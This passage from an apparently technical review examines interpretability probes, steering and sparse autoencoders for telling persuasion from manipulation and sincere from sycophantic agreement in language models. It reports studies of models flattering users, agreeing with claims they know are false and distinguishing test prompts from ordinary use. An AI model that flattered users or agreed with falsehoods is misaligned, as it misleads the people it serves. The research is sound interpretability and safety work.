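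The solution is to shuffle labels separately among the texts that contain the word and among those that don't. There are still 90 manipulative labels in the first group and 10 in the second, so the word detector still scores 90% and its selectivity is zero. A probe that tracks the facts would lose accuracy, because the shuffle changes which texts have which label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this method to test for a different shortcut. Its probes predicted success from a model's activations. Success was more common at some positions than others, so the probes could have done this just by detecting an activation's position. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than that of control probes with labels shuffled only within positions, by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

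### New phrasings, new topics and natural text

Researchers often split their texts into training and test sets at random, which puts the same phrasings and topics in both. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much one choice of phrasing can matter when the concept is whether a prompt looks like a test of the model or like ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use, and wrapped all 36 combinations around identical tasks.

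Two directions built from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different framings averaged only 0.37. Anyone who used only one pair of framings would have found an almost perfectly stable direction and had no reason to suspect that it depended on the phrasing. The choice of framings even affected conclusions about model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and probe score was 0.94 with one combination of framings and −0.82 with another. Adding more tasks would barely have helped. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, Noël's design scored 0.018 with one combination of framings. Unlimited tasks would raise that to 0.021, and unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

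A stricter test therefore leaves whole groups of texts out of the probe's training. Reblitz-Richardson sorted the context-dependent pairs into four types, according to whether the motive, the target, the consequence or the characters' roles determined the moral status. Probes trained on three types also worked on the fourth, which shared almost none of the telltale words. Memorized words therefore can't explain the result, but a general sense of pleasantness may, since "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are more pleasant words than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty". A few pairs go the other way. Giving bread to a hungry stranger is better than giving it to a wealthy one, although "hungry" is the less pleasant word.

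Texts that researchers collect rather than write are a harder test because nobody has matched or balanced them. Probes can fail badly even between two research datasets. One of Wang and colleagues' probes for Llama-3.1-70B scored 99.4% on data like its training data but recognized only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, another dataset. Jaipersaud and colleagues' persuasion probes carried over from GPT-4o's dialogues to human conversations about charity, but the small talk in those conversations showed that the success probe responded to friendliness as if it were persuasion.

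### Five ethical frameworks in six models

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) shows how much these controls matter, because the study added some of them late. It tested whether models represent different kinds of ethics separately or represent only a general sense of acceptable and unacceptable. The study used ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios with five parts: deontology (rules and duties), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue (character), justice (fairness) and commonsense (ordinary moral intuition). It covered six models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

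For each of the benchmark's five parts, the researchers trained probes at every layer to predict the benchmark's answer. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy peaked at about 95% for virtue but only 84% for utilitarianism. They then tested each probe on the other four parts, at a layer 65% of the way through the model. They reasoned that if the model used a single good–bad dimension, every probe should transfer about equally well. Transfer was very uneven. The deontology probe got 67% of virtue scenarios right, while the commonsense probe got 51% of justice scenarios right, which is about chance. The pattern also varied by model. In Qwen 2.5, virtue was separate from the other frameworks in both the 7-billion and the 72-billion-parameter versions, so the larger size didn't remove the separation. The probes gave high-confidence predictions even when they failed.

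Xu and colleagues also asked whether disagreement between probes goes along with indecision in what a model says. If $p_d$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities from the deontology and utilitarianism probes, their conflict score is

$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

where $c$ is a probe's confidence. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 give confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 and a conflict of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 also fall on opposite sides, but both probes are unsure, so the conflict is just 0.04.

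For scenarios with high and low conflict, they had the models answer ten times and measured how much the answers varied:

| Model | Scenarios | Correlation between conflict and varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.36 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.32 |

Correlations of this size account for roughly 8% to 13% of the variation in how much the answers differed. Harder scenarios might also cause both the disagreement and the indecision. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for difficulty.

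Three further checks followed the paper's submission. One, a preliminary analysis, suggested that more complex or ambiguous scenarios may raise both the disagreement and the indecision. When the test scenarios were reworded without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions for the old and new versions correlated only weakly, so the probes depended partly on the benchmark's phrasing. Steering along the probe directions changed whether the model preferred answer A or answer B but didn't make its ethical judgements more accurate.

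Xu and colleagues still regard the uneven transfer as a sound finding, because a generic surface cue would have transferred evenly. But a cue specific to one framework would have transferred unevenly, and each framework had its own question. For justice it was "Is this scenario just?", and for virtue it was whether a behaviour reflected a trait. Transfer could be better between some frameworks simply because their prompts are more alike. The utilitarian prompts were the most unusual. Each contained two scenarios and the question of which was preferable, so the probe learned whether the better scenario was in position A or B. It is unclear what that probe's score means for a single scenario about someone's duty, or what a "conflict" between it and the deontology probe means.

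### Crossing the word with the facts

Asking every question about every scenario would have separated the effect of the frameworks from the effect of their templates. The equivalent for persuasion and manipulation is a two-by-two set of stories, in which the events are either persuasion or manipulation and the story calls them either "persuasion" or "manipulation".

Dana works for a charity. In the open version of the story, she tells Mark this and shows him the charity's accounts. In the covert version, she poses as another donor and shows him the same accounts. Mark gives £50 either way. A neighbour who knows only that Mark gave money then remarks either that Dana persuaded him or that she manipulated him. The remark comes from an uninformed neighbour because, if the narrator called an open conversation manipulation, a careful reader might suspect that the story had left something out.

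Here are **invented** scores for two probes, one on a model that represents only the words and one on a model that represents the facts. Each score is the probability that the story shows manipulation, defined here as covert influence.

| Neighbour's word | Facts | Word-reading model | Fact-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "persuaded" | Open | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "persuaded" | Covert | 0.15 | 0.85 |
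| "manipulated" | Open | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| "manipulated" | Covert | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Most collections of text would contain mainly the first and last rows, where word and facts agree. Both probes are perfect on those rows, so more data of that kind could not distinguish the models. In the middle rows, the first probe gets both stories wrong and the second gets both right. The effect of the facts is the average score for covert stories minus the average for open ones, which is 0.05 for the word-reading model and 0.75 for the fact-reading one. The effect of the word is 0.75 for the word-reading model and 0.05 for the fact-reading one.

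A single summary number can hide the failure. The word-reading probe ranks three of the four covert–open pairs correctly, so its AUROC over all four rows is 0.75, which might look decent. On the two middle rows alone, its AUROC is 0.

The facts are also described in words, so if every covert story says that Dana "poses" as someone, a probe can learn that verb instead of the moral difference. The stories need to describe covert influence in many ways, with some of those descriptions held back for testing. The test also needs a words-only baseline that ignores the neighbour's remark.

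Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied this design to Llama-3.1-8B, crossing a prompt's purpose (testing a model or using it) with its format (exam-style or casual). A probe trained only on exam-style tests and casual requests, where purpose and format agree, scored almost perfectly on prompts of those two kinds. But it classified 94.5% of ordinary requests in exam format as tests, and it missed every casual test. A new probe trained on all four combinations misclassified 7.2% of the exam-format requests and none of the casual tests.

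The first probe's failure didn't mean that the model lacked the distinction. Training on the two agreeing cells shows which cue a probe relies on, and training on all four shows whether the other cue can be read as well. There is still some doubt about the second probe, because the four cells came from different sources. The casual tests were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, and another language model had rewritten the exam-style requests. The probe could have learned to recognize these sources, since every source in the test data had also appeared in training.

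### Rules, consequences and verdicts

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, used a two-by-two design for moral questions. One factor was the type of reasoning the question invited. Some questions mentioned a rule ("Given the social rule that…"), while others asked about outcomes and their effects on people. The other factor was the verdict, acceptable or unacceptable. The scenarios came from ETHICS and two other benchmarks, and the 720 training examples were split evenly, with 180 in each cell.

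Shi trained one probe for the type of reasoning and one for the verdict, which gave two directions, DIR-A and DIR-B. These are the correlations in Qwen2.5-7B between each direction's scores and the two factors:

| Direction | Type of reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DIR-A | 0.899 | 0.025 |
| DIR-B | 0.022 | 0.856 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results. The balanced design contributes to this pattern because the two factors are uncorrelated in the training data, so a score that correlates at 0.899 with one can't correlate at more than about 0.44 with the other. Still, the observed 0.025 is far below that limit, so a score can track the type of reasoning while barely tracking the verdict. Shi calls the directions orthogonal because their scores are almost uncorrelated (0.03), but this correlation doesn't measure the cosine similarity of the directions.

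To test whether DIR-A affects behaviour, Shi added it to the activations and measured the change in the odds of answering "acceptable" rather than "unacceptable". Almost any large change to the activations can disturb a model, so the test also needs random directions of the same size. DIR-A shifted the log odds by 1.715 on average, which amounts to multiplying or dividing the odds by about 5.6. Two random directions shifted them by 0.778 and 0.640, or factors of about 2.2 and 1.9.

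Two random directions are too few for a reliable comparison. Sahoo and colleagues used 20 when they steered between types of reasoning. Their chosen direction scored 40.0%, compared with an average of 31.7% for the random ones, but five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, giving a p-value of 0.286. By the same counting rule, the lowest possible p-value with two random directions is one in three, even if the chosen direction beats both.

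Shi also wrote ten pairs of questions in which the rule and the consequences point to opposite answers. In one, a doctor has a single dose of a drug and must choose between a child and a 70-year-old who was first in the queue. Steering along DIR-A raised the number of correct answers to the rule questions from four out of ten to seven and left the number for the consequence questions at eight. Shi takes this contrast as evidence that DIR-A doesn't simply push the model towards "acceptable", but a difference of three answers is weak evidence. The direction of the effect is also unsettled. For rule questions about acceptable acts, Shi reports a shift of +2.025 in the main experiment but −1.084 at the same layer and strength in a comparison of layers.

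The controls for wording are the most informative part. All these classifiers had to identify the type of reasoning, first on benchmark questions and then on 32 questions with entirely new phrasing:

| Classifier | Benchmark questions | New phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 100% | 50.0% |
| Words and two-word phrases | 100% | 43.8% |
| Hand-picked keywords | 87.9% | 75.0% |
| Probe on activations | 100% | 59.4% |

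The probe's 59.4% accuracy is 19 correct answers out of 32, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A short list of keywords did better. When Shi held out one whole benchmark source at a time, the probe scored at least 90% on three of the four sources, but those three used very similar question templates. In the fourth, rule and consequence questions began with the same words, and accuracy fell to 51.7%.

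Ablating the two directions had almost no selective effect, so the model doesn't depend on them alone. DIR-A also didn't predict which type of reasoning the model used when the question favoured neither. Shi therefore claims only that models are sensitive to how a moral question is framed, and they may be responding mostly to particular phrases. For persuasion and manipulation, the experiment is mainly useful as a design to repeat with more phrasings and more random directions.

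### When people disagree about the label

All these tests compare a probe with labels that somebody assigned. Labels for manipulation are often disputed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion as contentious in practice. For *MentalManip* (2024), three people judged whether each dialogue contained manipulation. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators), was 0.596. Five students who labelled conversations between several people for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reached only 0.429. They found shaming and anger fairly easy to judge but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence.

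When annotators disagree, datasets usually take the majority label, so a probe can lose points for an answer that two out of five annotators gave. Suppose the annotators agree on 70 of 100 dialogues and split three to two on the other 30. A probe that gets all 70 unanimous cases right and matches the majority in half of the disputed ones scores 85%, without making any mistake that all the annotators would recognize. Another probe could also score 85% by getting 15 unanimous cases wrong and matching the majority in every disputed one. Reporting accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed cases would distinguish the two probes.

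*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) trained classifiers that modelled each annotator of moral texts individually and found that the disagreements followed learnable patterns, which suggests they aren't just carelessness. Some annotators may, for example, count pressure as manipulation while others require trickery. A probe that poorly predicts the majority's labels might closely match the labels of one such group, and this would be worth checking before concluding that the model has confused two concepts.

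Having a language model assign the labels doesn't remove the problem and can make the labels depend on wording again. In *CogManip* (2026), an AI judge's manipulation scores correlated with human scores at 0.459, even after adjusting for how harshly each person scored. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) found that models relied heavily on surface cues to recognize moralizing speech, while people caught more of the implicit cases. The AI judge in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) looked for cues such as appeals to fear and guilt. A probe trained on labels like these might learn to detect any mention of guilt, including in an honest reminder of a broken promise.

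Annotators can agree more closely when the questions are narrower. Three annotators for *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) read the same 100 dilemmas and agreed only weakly on which action was preferable, with a kappa of 0.32 to 0.36, but their kappa was 0.92 on what would be best for the person described. Annotators of the charity stories could likewise answer whether Dana hid her employer, whether Mark ended up with a false belief and whether he would have lost anything by refusing. Researchers can then convert those answers into a separate set of labels for each account of manipulation and test one probe against all of them.

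## Do models separate sincere from sycophantic agreement?

Agreement is easier to label than manipulation, at least when it concerns facts. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and a model agrees, we can tell that it has agreed with a mistake without needing a theory of influence. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of language models to flatter users or go along with them at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses simple questions like this one to test whether models represent sincere and sycophantic agreement separately. Its experiments examine whether the two can be decoded, have distinct directions and can be controlled separately.

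### The same words, right or wrong

They sorted replies by whether the model agreed with the user and whether its answer was correct:

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

A third behaviour, *sycophantic praise*, is exaggerated praise of the user ("You are brilliant"), whether or not the answer is correct.

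The questions came from nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight of facts such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. A model that calculates 18 − 12 as 5 isn't being sycophantic when it agrees with that answer, so the researchers kept only questions the model could reliably answer. When asked neutrally, it had to answer correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts and rate the correct answer at least 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up.

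For praise, they introduced the user as a mathematics professor at Caltech, so that calling the user brilliant for doing a subtraction would be clearly undeserved. They also varied the wording and added lukewarm remarks like "That's a passable question", so that a direction for praise couldn't just detect any comment on the user.

For each behaviour, the researchers then subtracted the mean activation on all other examples from the mean on examples of that behaviour, using activations from the end of the reply. The model almost never agreed with a false claim on its own on such easy questions, so they presumably had to supply the sycophantic replies. The resulting directions may therefore reflect how a model processes a sycophantic reply more than how it generates one.

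### A distinction that appears in later layers

In the early layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 their cosine similarity was about 0.07. From layer 30 they partly realigned. As the directions diverged, they also separated the two kinds of agreement better, with an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. Praise was detectable by layer 8, and its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions throughout.

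In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier distinguished agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but sorted sincere from sycophantic agreement correctly only 53% of the time. In late layers, it sorted them correctly 93% of the time. This order makes sense, since a model can detect agreement by comparing the reply with the user's claim, while checking the claim takes arithmetic or memory. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same early overlap and later separation in three other models.

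### Steering one kind of agreement

To test for separate control, they steered along each direction, one layer at a time, and measured how often each behaviour occurred. They summarised the result with a *selectivity ratio*:

$$s = \frac{\text{change in the target behaviour}}{\max(1,\ \text{largest change in another behaviour})}$$

Both changes are in percentage points. The floor of one point stops a tiny side effect from producing an enormous ratio. These are the average changes across all layers:

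| Model | Target | Change in target | Largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
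| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The averages include many layers where steering did little. In 54% of Qwen3-30B's layers, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed it by at least three points, with a ratio of at least three. Spillover was largest for praise in Llama-3.1-8B. The praise figures come from an artificial task in which the model completed the phrase "you are" and a classifier rated the adjective. They measure how flattering the model is when it has to describe the user, which may differ from how often it volunteers praise.

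The figures for agreement have a more serious weakness. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim (genuine agreement) and almost no false ones (sycophantic agreement). Steering towards sycophantic agreement therefore couldn't raise genuine agreement, and steering away from genuine agreement could hardly lower sycophantic agreement. A single direction for agreeing with anything would have looked selective in both tests. Ruling it out requires questions on which both rates can rise or fall.

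### Harder questions and longer conversations

The researchers' next test comes closer to this. It used questions about popular misconceptions, such as what lies under Denver Airport, with no filter for what the model knew. Unsteered, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of replies and with a true claim in 6.2%. The steering was eight times as strong as before, but the effects were much smaller:

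| Steering | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Away from sycophantic agreement | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Away from genuine agreement | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Towards genuine agreement | +0.9 | +2.9 |

The selectivity ratios were 4.5 for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 for genuine agreement. Genuine agreement had room to rise here, as the last row shows, but steering towards sycophantic agreement barely changed it. This is better evidence against a single agreement direction than the arithmetic results. The gap is narrower in relative terms, though, since steering away from sycophantic agreement removed about 9% of agreement with misinformation and 3% of agreement with true claims. The model may also have believed some of the misconceptions, in which case those "sycophantic" replies were honest mistakes.

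SYCON-Bench tests longer conversations, in which a user keeps pressing a false belief for several turns. Vennemeyer and colleagues built new directions from labelled replies in this benchmark. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But the number of times the model reversed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 with the sycophantic direction and 0.10 with the genuine one. They call the effects of the genuine-agreement direction negligible, which fits the result for how early the model gave in much better than the result for reversals.

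### Removing one behaviour's directions

As a further check, they collected each behaviour's directions from all nine datasets and removed from the activations the subspace that those directions span. If two behaviours shared a representation, removing one behaviour's subspace should make the other behaviour undetectable.

Removing a behaviour's own subspace lowered its AUROC to about chance. This was almost guaranteed, because the direction used for scoring lies in the subspace that was removed, so the effects on the other behaviours are more informative. In early layers, removing the genuine-agreement subspace made sycophantic agreement harder to detect, which again suggests a shared agreement signal. In later layers, each behaviour stayed detectable after the others' subspaces were removed. Steering also remained selective after the researchers removed the subspaces of the two behaviours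 they weren't targeting.

### Sycophancy or known falsehood?

Genuine and sycophantic agreement differ in these experiments by whether the user's claim is true. A model could therefore produce all these results without representing flattery at all. Suppose one number in its activations records whether the reply agrees with the user, and another whether the reply is true:

| Reply | Activation | Score along (1, −1) |
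|---|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Sycophantic agreement | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Correct disagreement | (−1, 1) | −2 |
| Incorrect disagreement | (−1, −1) | 0 |

Subtracting the average of the other three rows from each agreement row gives a direction parallel to (1, −1) for sycophantic agreement and one parallel to (1, 1) for genuine agreement. The cosine between these directions is 0. If an early layer has barely begun to compute truth and the second number is only ±0.07, the cosine is 0.99. When the second number reaches ±0.93, the cosine is 0.07. The cosine could therefore have fallen across the layers of Qwen3-30B because the truth signal grew until it was about as strong as the agreement signal.

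Steering this toy model would also look selective. Suppose the model picks the available reply that has the higher dot product with its activation. When the user's claim is false, it can agree falsely, (1, −1), or disagree correctly, (−1, 1), and adding (1, −1) to the activation favours agreeing. When the claim is true, it can agree correctly, (1, 1), or disagree falsely, (−1, −1), and adding (1, −1) changes neither dot product. The model would also pass the removal check, because removing (1, 1) leaves (1, −1) unchanged.

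Falsehood alone can't explain the results, because a classifier that detected only falsehood would mistake incorrect disagreement for sycophantic agreement. In the late layers of Llama-3.3-70B, the classifier never mistook a disagreement for either kind of agreement. The results could still reflect agreement combined with known falsehood, which is useful to detect but doesn't show why the model agreed. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy by the loss of independent judgement and doesn't require the user to be wrong. By that definition, a model that would endorse whatever a user believed is sycophantic even when the user is right.

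A test that could decide between the two readings would vary the falsehood and the reason for the reply independently:

| | The model knows the reply is false | The model doesn't think the reply is false |
|---|---|---|
| It replies this way because of the user's view | Agrees that 18 − 12 is 5 | Tells a cat lover that cats are better, and a dog lover that dogs are |
| It replies this way for another reason | Says 18 − 12 is 5 because it was told to lie | Agrees that 18 − 12 is 6 |

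Researchers would build a direction from the first and last cells, as before, and test it on the other two. If the direction represents known falsehood, the instructed lie should score high and the remarks about pets should score low. These scores should be reversed if it represents deference to the user.

Most sycophancy datasets can't show whether models separate sincere from sycophantic agreement. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a dataset of up to a million examples in which the assistant always agrees and the label records only whether the user's claim is false, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting falsehood. If a dataset instead contrasts sycophantic agreement with disagreement, a probe can succeed by detecting agreement of any kind. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this weakness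 in its own sycophancy probes, which were not tested on distinguishing sycophantic from genuine agreement.

### Later tests of the falsehood explanation

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes for ordinary falsehood also detect sycophantic lies. They asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then asked them again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They kept the cases where the model abandoned its original answer for the user's, so the sycophantic answers were the model's own.

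Probes trained on plain true and false statements had an AUROC of only 0.62 on sycophantic lies, and 0.59 in a smaller Llama model. They should have done much better if the models represented sycophantic agreement simply as stating a known falsehood. In the base versions of both models, before they were trained as chat assistants, the AUROC was 0.74. A probe trained on every kind of falsehood together did well on all of them, so sycophantic lies do share some direction with other falsehoods inside the models.

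*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) seemingly found the opposite. Pandey gave models prompts like "I believe the answer is X. Am I correct?" and computed a direction from the difference in means between wrong and right answers. In six models, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.73 with the direction separating false statements from true ones. Probes trained on the users' claims also worked on plain statements, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey concluded that models detect the user's error but agree anyway.

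Pandey suggests that trained probes like those of Ying and colleagues pick up details specific to one task, and that a difference in means avoids this, but the probes that transferred well in Pandey's own experiments were also trained classifiers. The results more likely differ because the two studies measured different things. Pandey read the activations before the model replied, while Ying and colleagues read the replies themselves. Pandey's prompts differed only in whether the user was right, so we would expect some overlap with falsehood. A model might represent a user's error much like any other error and still represent giving in to the user differently.

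Pandey also tested the effect of switching off *attention heads*, the units that make up each attention part. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off 13 of the 208 heads raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed (69% to 70%). These heads respond to falsehood both in users' claims and in plain statements, so the model apparently uses this signal to avoid agreeing with users who are wrong. In Qwen3-8B, however, the same kind of intervention reduced sycophancy by 61 points.

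Other evidence suggests that models represent sycophancy as more than just falsehood. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied models that gave a correct answer and then dropped it when the user asked, "are you sure?" In Gemma-3-4B, the directions for this behaviour and for truthfulness had an average cosine of −0.22. If caving in were the opposite of truthfulness, the cosine would be near −1. Steering towards truthfulness made answers more accurate but left the rate of caving in about the same, whereas steering against sycophancy reduced it from 40.7% to 34.4%. The two directions came from different kinds of conversation, which may partly explain why the cosine was not closer to −1.

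Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced sycophantic agreement partly to a few attention heads in early layers. These heads carry the user's opinion to the end of the prompt, where it biases the model's choice of answer. Switching them off substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact.

Matters of taste make it possible to study agreement without falsehood, since opinions about them are neither true nor false. For claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", Pandey's direction for agreeing rather than disagreeing had an absolute cosine of less than 0.14 with the direction for falsehood, so such agreement is not represented as a kind of falsehood. But the agreement direction doesn't distinguish deferring to the user from giving an opinion the model would have given anyway.

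These results make it unlikely that models represent sycophantic agreement only as known falsehood. They do not establish that models represent deference, because no experiment tested the same set of directions on all four cells of the table. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes two more comparisons: attributing the same wrong answer to the user or to an outside source, and varying whether the user can see the reply. Either change should shift activations along a direction for pleasing the user, but not along a direction for falsehood.

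### Why one coarse vector still works

Earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with a single vector, without distinguishing agreement from praise or sincere agreement from flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that a difference in means computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture, so steering along it changes all of them. In the toy model, subtracting the average disagreement from the average agreement gives a direction parallel to (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.71 with both kinds of agreement. Steering against it would make the model less likely to agree with true claims as well as false ones.

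Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, measured this risk in Llama-3-8B by having users take both sides of 25 topics. When prompted to chat like a friend, the model agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On topics where it agreed with both sides, its average agreement rate was 93%. Buchan then steered the model with a vector computed from agreement and disagreement in general. This reduced sycophantic agreement by 89%, but also reduced agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. With a neutral prompt and half the steering strength, agreement with correct statements fell from 100% to 70%. A test that used only false claims would have missed this drop, because the model already rejected those claims.

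Buchan also found that sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different subspaces, although the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both. The sycophantic examples were mostly about tastes and the factual ones about science, so the difference between the subspaces may be due to topic. The vector came from layer 8, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement were still closely aligned in the early layers of the models they examined. A vector built from separately labelled examples in a later layer might do less damage.

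### When is praise sycophantic?

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement with sincere agreement, but they counted all praise as sycophantic. Their praise direction therefore separates lavish praise from little or no praise, and it may respond just as strongly to deserved praise.

The difficulty is that no answer key says how much praise is deserved. Praising a five-year-old for adding 5 and 5 is kind, while the same words to a mathematics professor are absurd. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, handle this by estimating how much praise a situation warrants and counting only the excess:

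$$W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta\,(V - E)\big), \qquad \text{excess} = \max(0,\ P - W)$$

$P$ is the amount of praise in the reply, $V$ is the quality of the user's contribution, and $E$ is the quality expected from someone like that user. The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the warranted praise $W$ within bounds. The researchers fitted $\alpha$, $\beta_0$ and $\beta$ to human judgements. They calculate the excess separately for praise of the person, their effort and their result, then take a weighted sum of the three.

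With invented settings of $\alpha = 1$, $\beta_0 = -2$ and $\beta = 5$, a correct answer ($V = 1$) from a child with an expected score of 0.2 warrants praise of 0.88. The same answer from a professor with an expected score of 1 warrants 0.12. Praise of 0.7 is therefore not excessive for the child, but it is 0.58 too high for the professor.

By this measure, 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1% for GPT-5.4, 29.0% for Qwen3-30B and 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Excessive praise was much more common where quality is hard to judge. Sonnet's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. The moral reasoning figure depends on a scoring rubric for moral arguments, so a more generous rubric would lower it.

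The measure matched the researchers' labels well, with an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.700 for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. But people disagree about the labels. Two of the researchers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.742 with each other. Two experienced schoolteachers, given only a definition of praise, had a kappa of 0.581 with each other and averaged 0.454 with the researchers. Vennemeyer and colleagues accept that any threshold for excess is a value judgement that varies between cultures and settings, so they leave the parameters adjustable.

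Warranted praise also isn't quite the same as sincere praise. A model that praises everything will sometimes praise good work, just as a model that agrees with every user will sometimes be right. To look for sincerity, researchers could train one version of a model to praise only good work and another to praise everything, then compare their activations when both give the same deserved praise.

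## Do sparse autoencoders find a separate feature for each concept?

Vennemeyer and colleagues could build directions for sincere and sycophantic agreement because they had already sorted the replies. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't need sorted texts. It is a second network trained only on a model's activations, and it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. If one feature responded to persuasion and another to manipulation, that might suggest that the model itself distinguishes the two.

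### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Gemma-2-2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers, so its activation space has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another. The model presumably uses far more concepts than that. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, it represents them with directions that are not quite at right angles, which causes little interference because only a few concepts are present at any one token. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover those directions.

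An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, and the decoder adds up the dictionary directions $d_j$, each multiplied by its strength:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature *fires* when its strength is above zero. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

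$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss for every active feature, so most features stay at zero. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B and allowed between 80 and 320 of them to be active per token, depending on the setting.

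In the earlier toy model, the average activation was (1, 1) for neutral text, (5, 4) for persuasive text and (4, 5) for manipulative text. Suppose an SAE has the dictionary directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), a decoder constant of (1, 1), and encoder weights of (5, −5) for the first feature and (−5, 5) for the second. For the persuasive average, the first feature gets 25 − 20 = 5 and the second gets −5, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder returns (1, 1) + 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (5, 4), a perfect reconstruction. An SAE with only one feature for both kinds of text, along (0.71, 0.71), does worse. With $\lambda = 0.1$:

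| Dictionary | (5, 4) becomes | (4, 5) becomes | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One shared feature | (4.5, 4.5) | (4.5, 4.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Two features halve the loss on these texts, but whether the SAE learns both depends on how much other features would lower the average loss. If one token in 10,000 comes from such texts, the second feature lowers the average loss by 0.00005. A feature that saves 0.01 on one token in 100 lowers it by twice as much. An SAE with a full dictionary could therefore leave out a distinction that the model makes.

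### Where the labels come from

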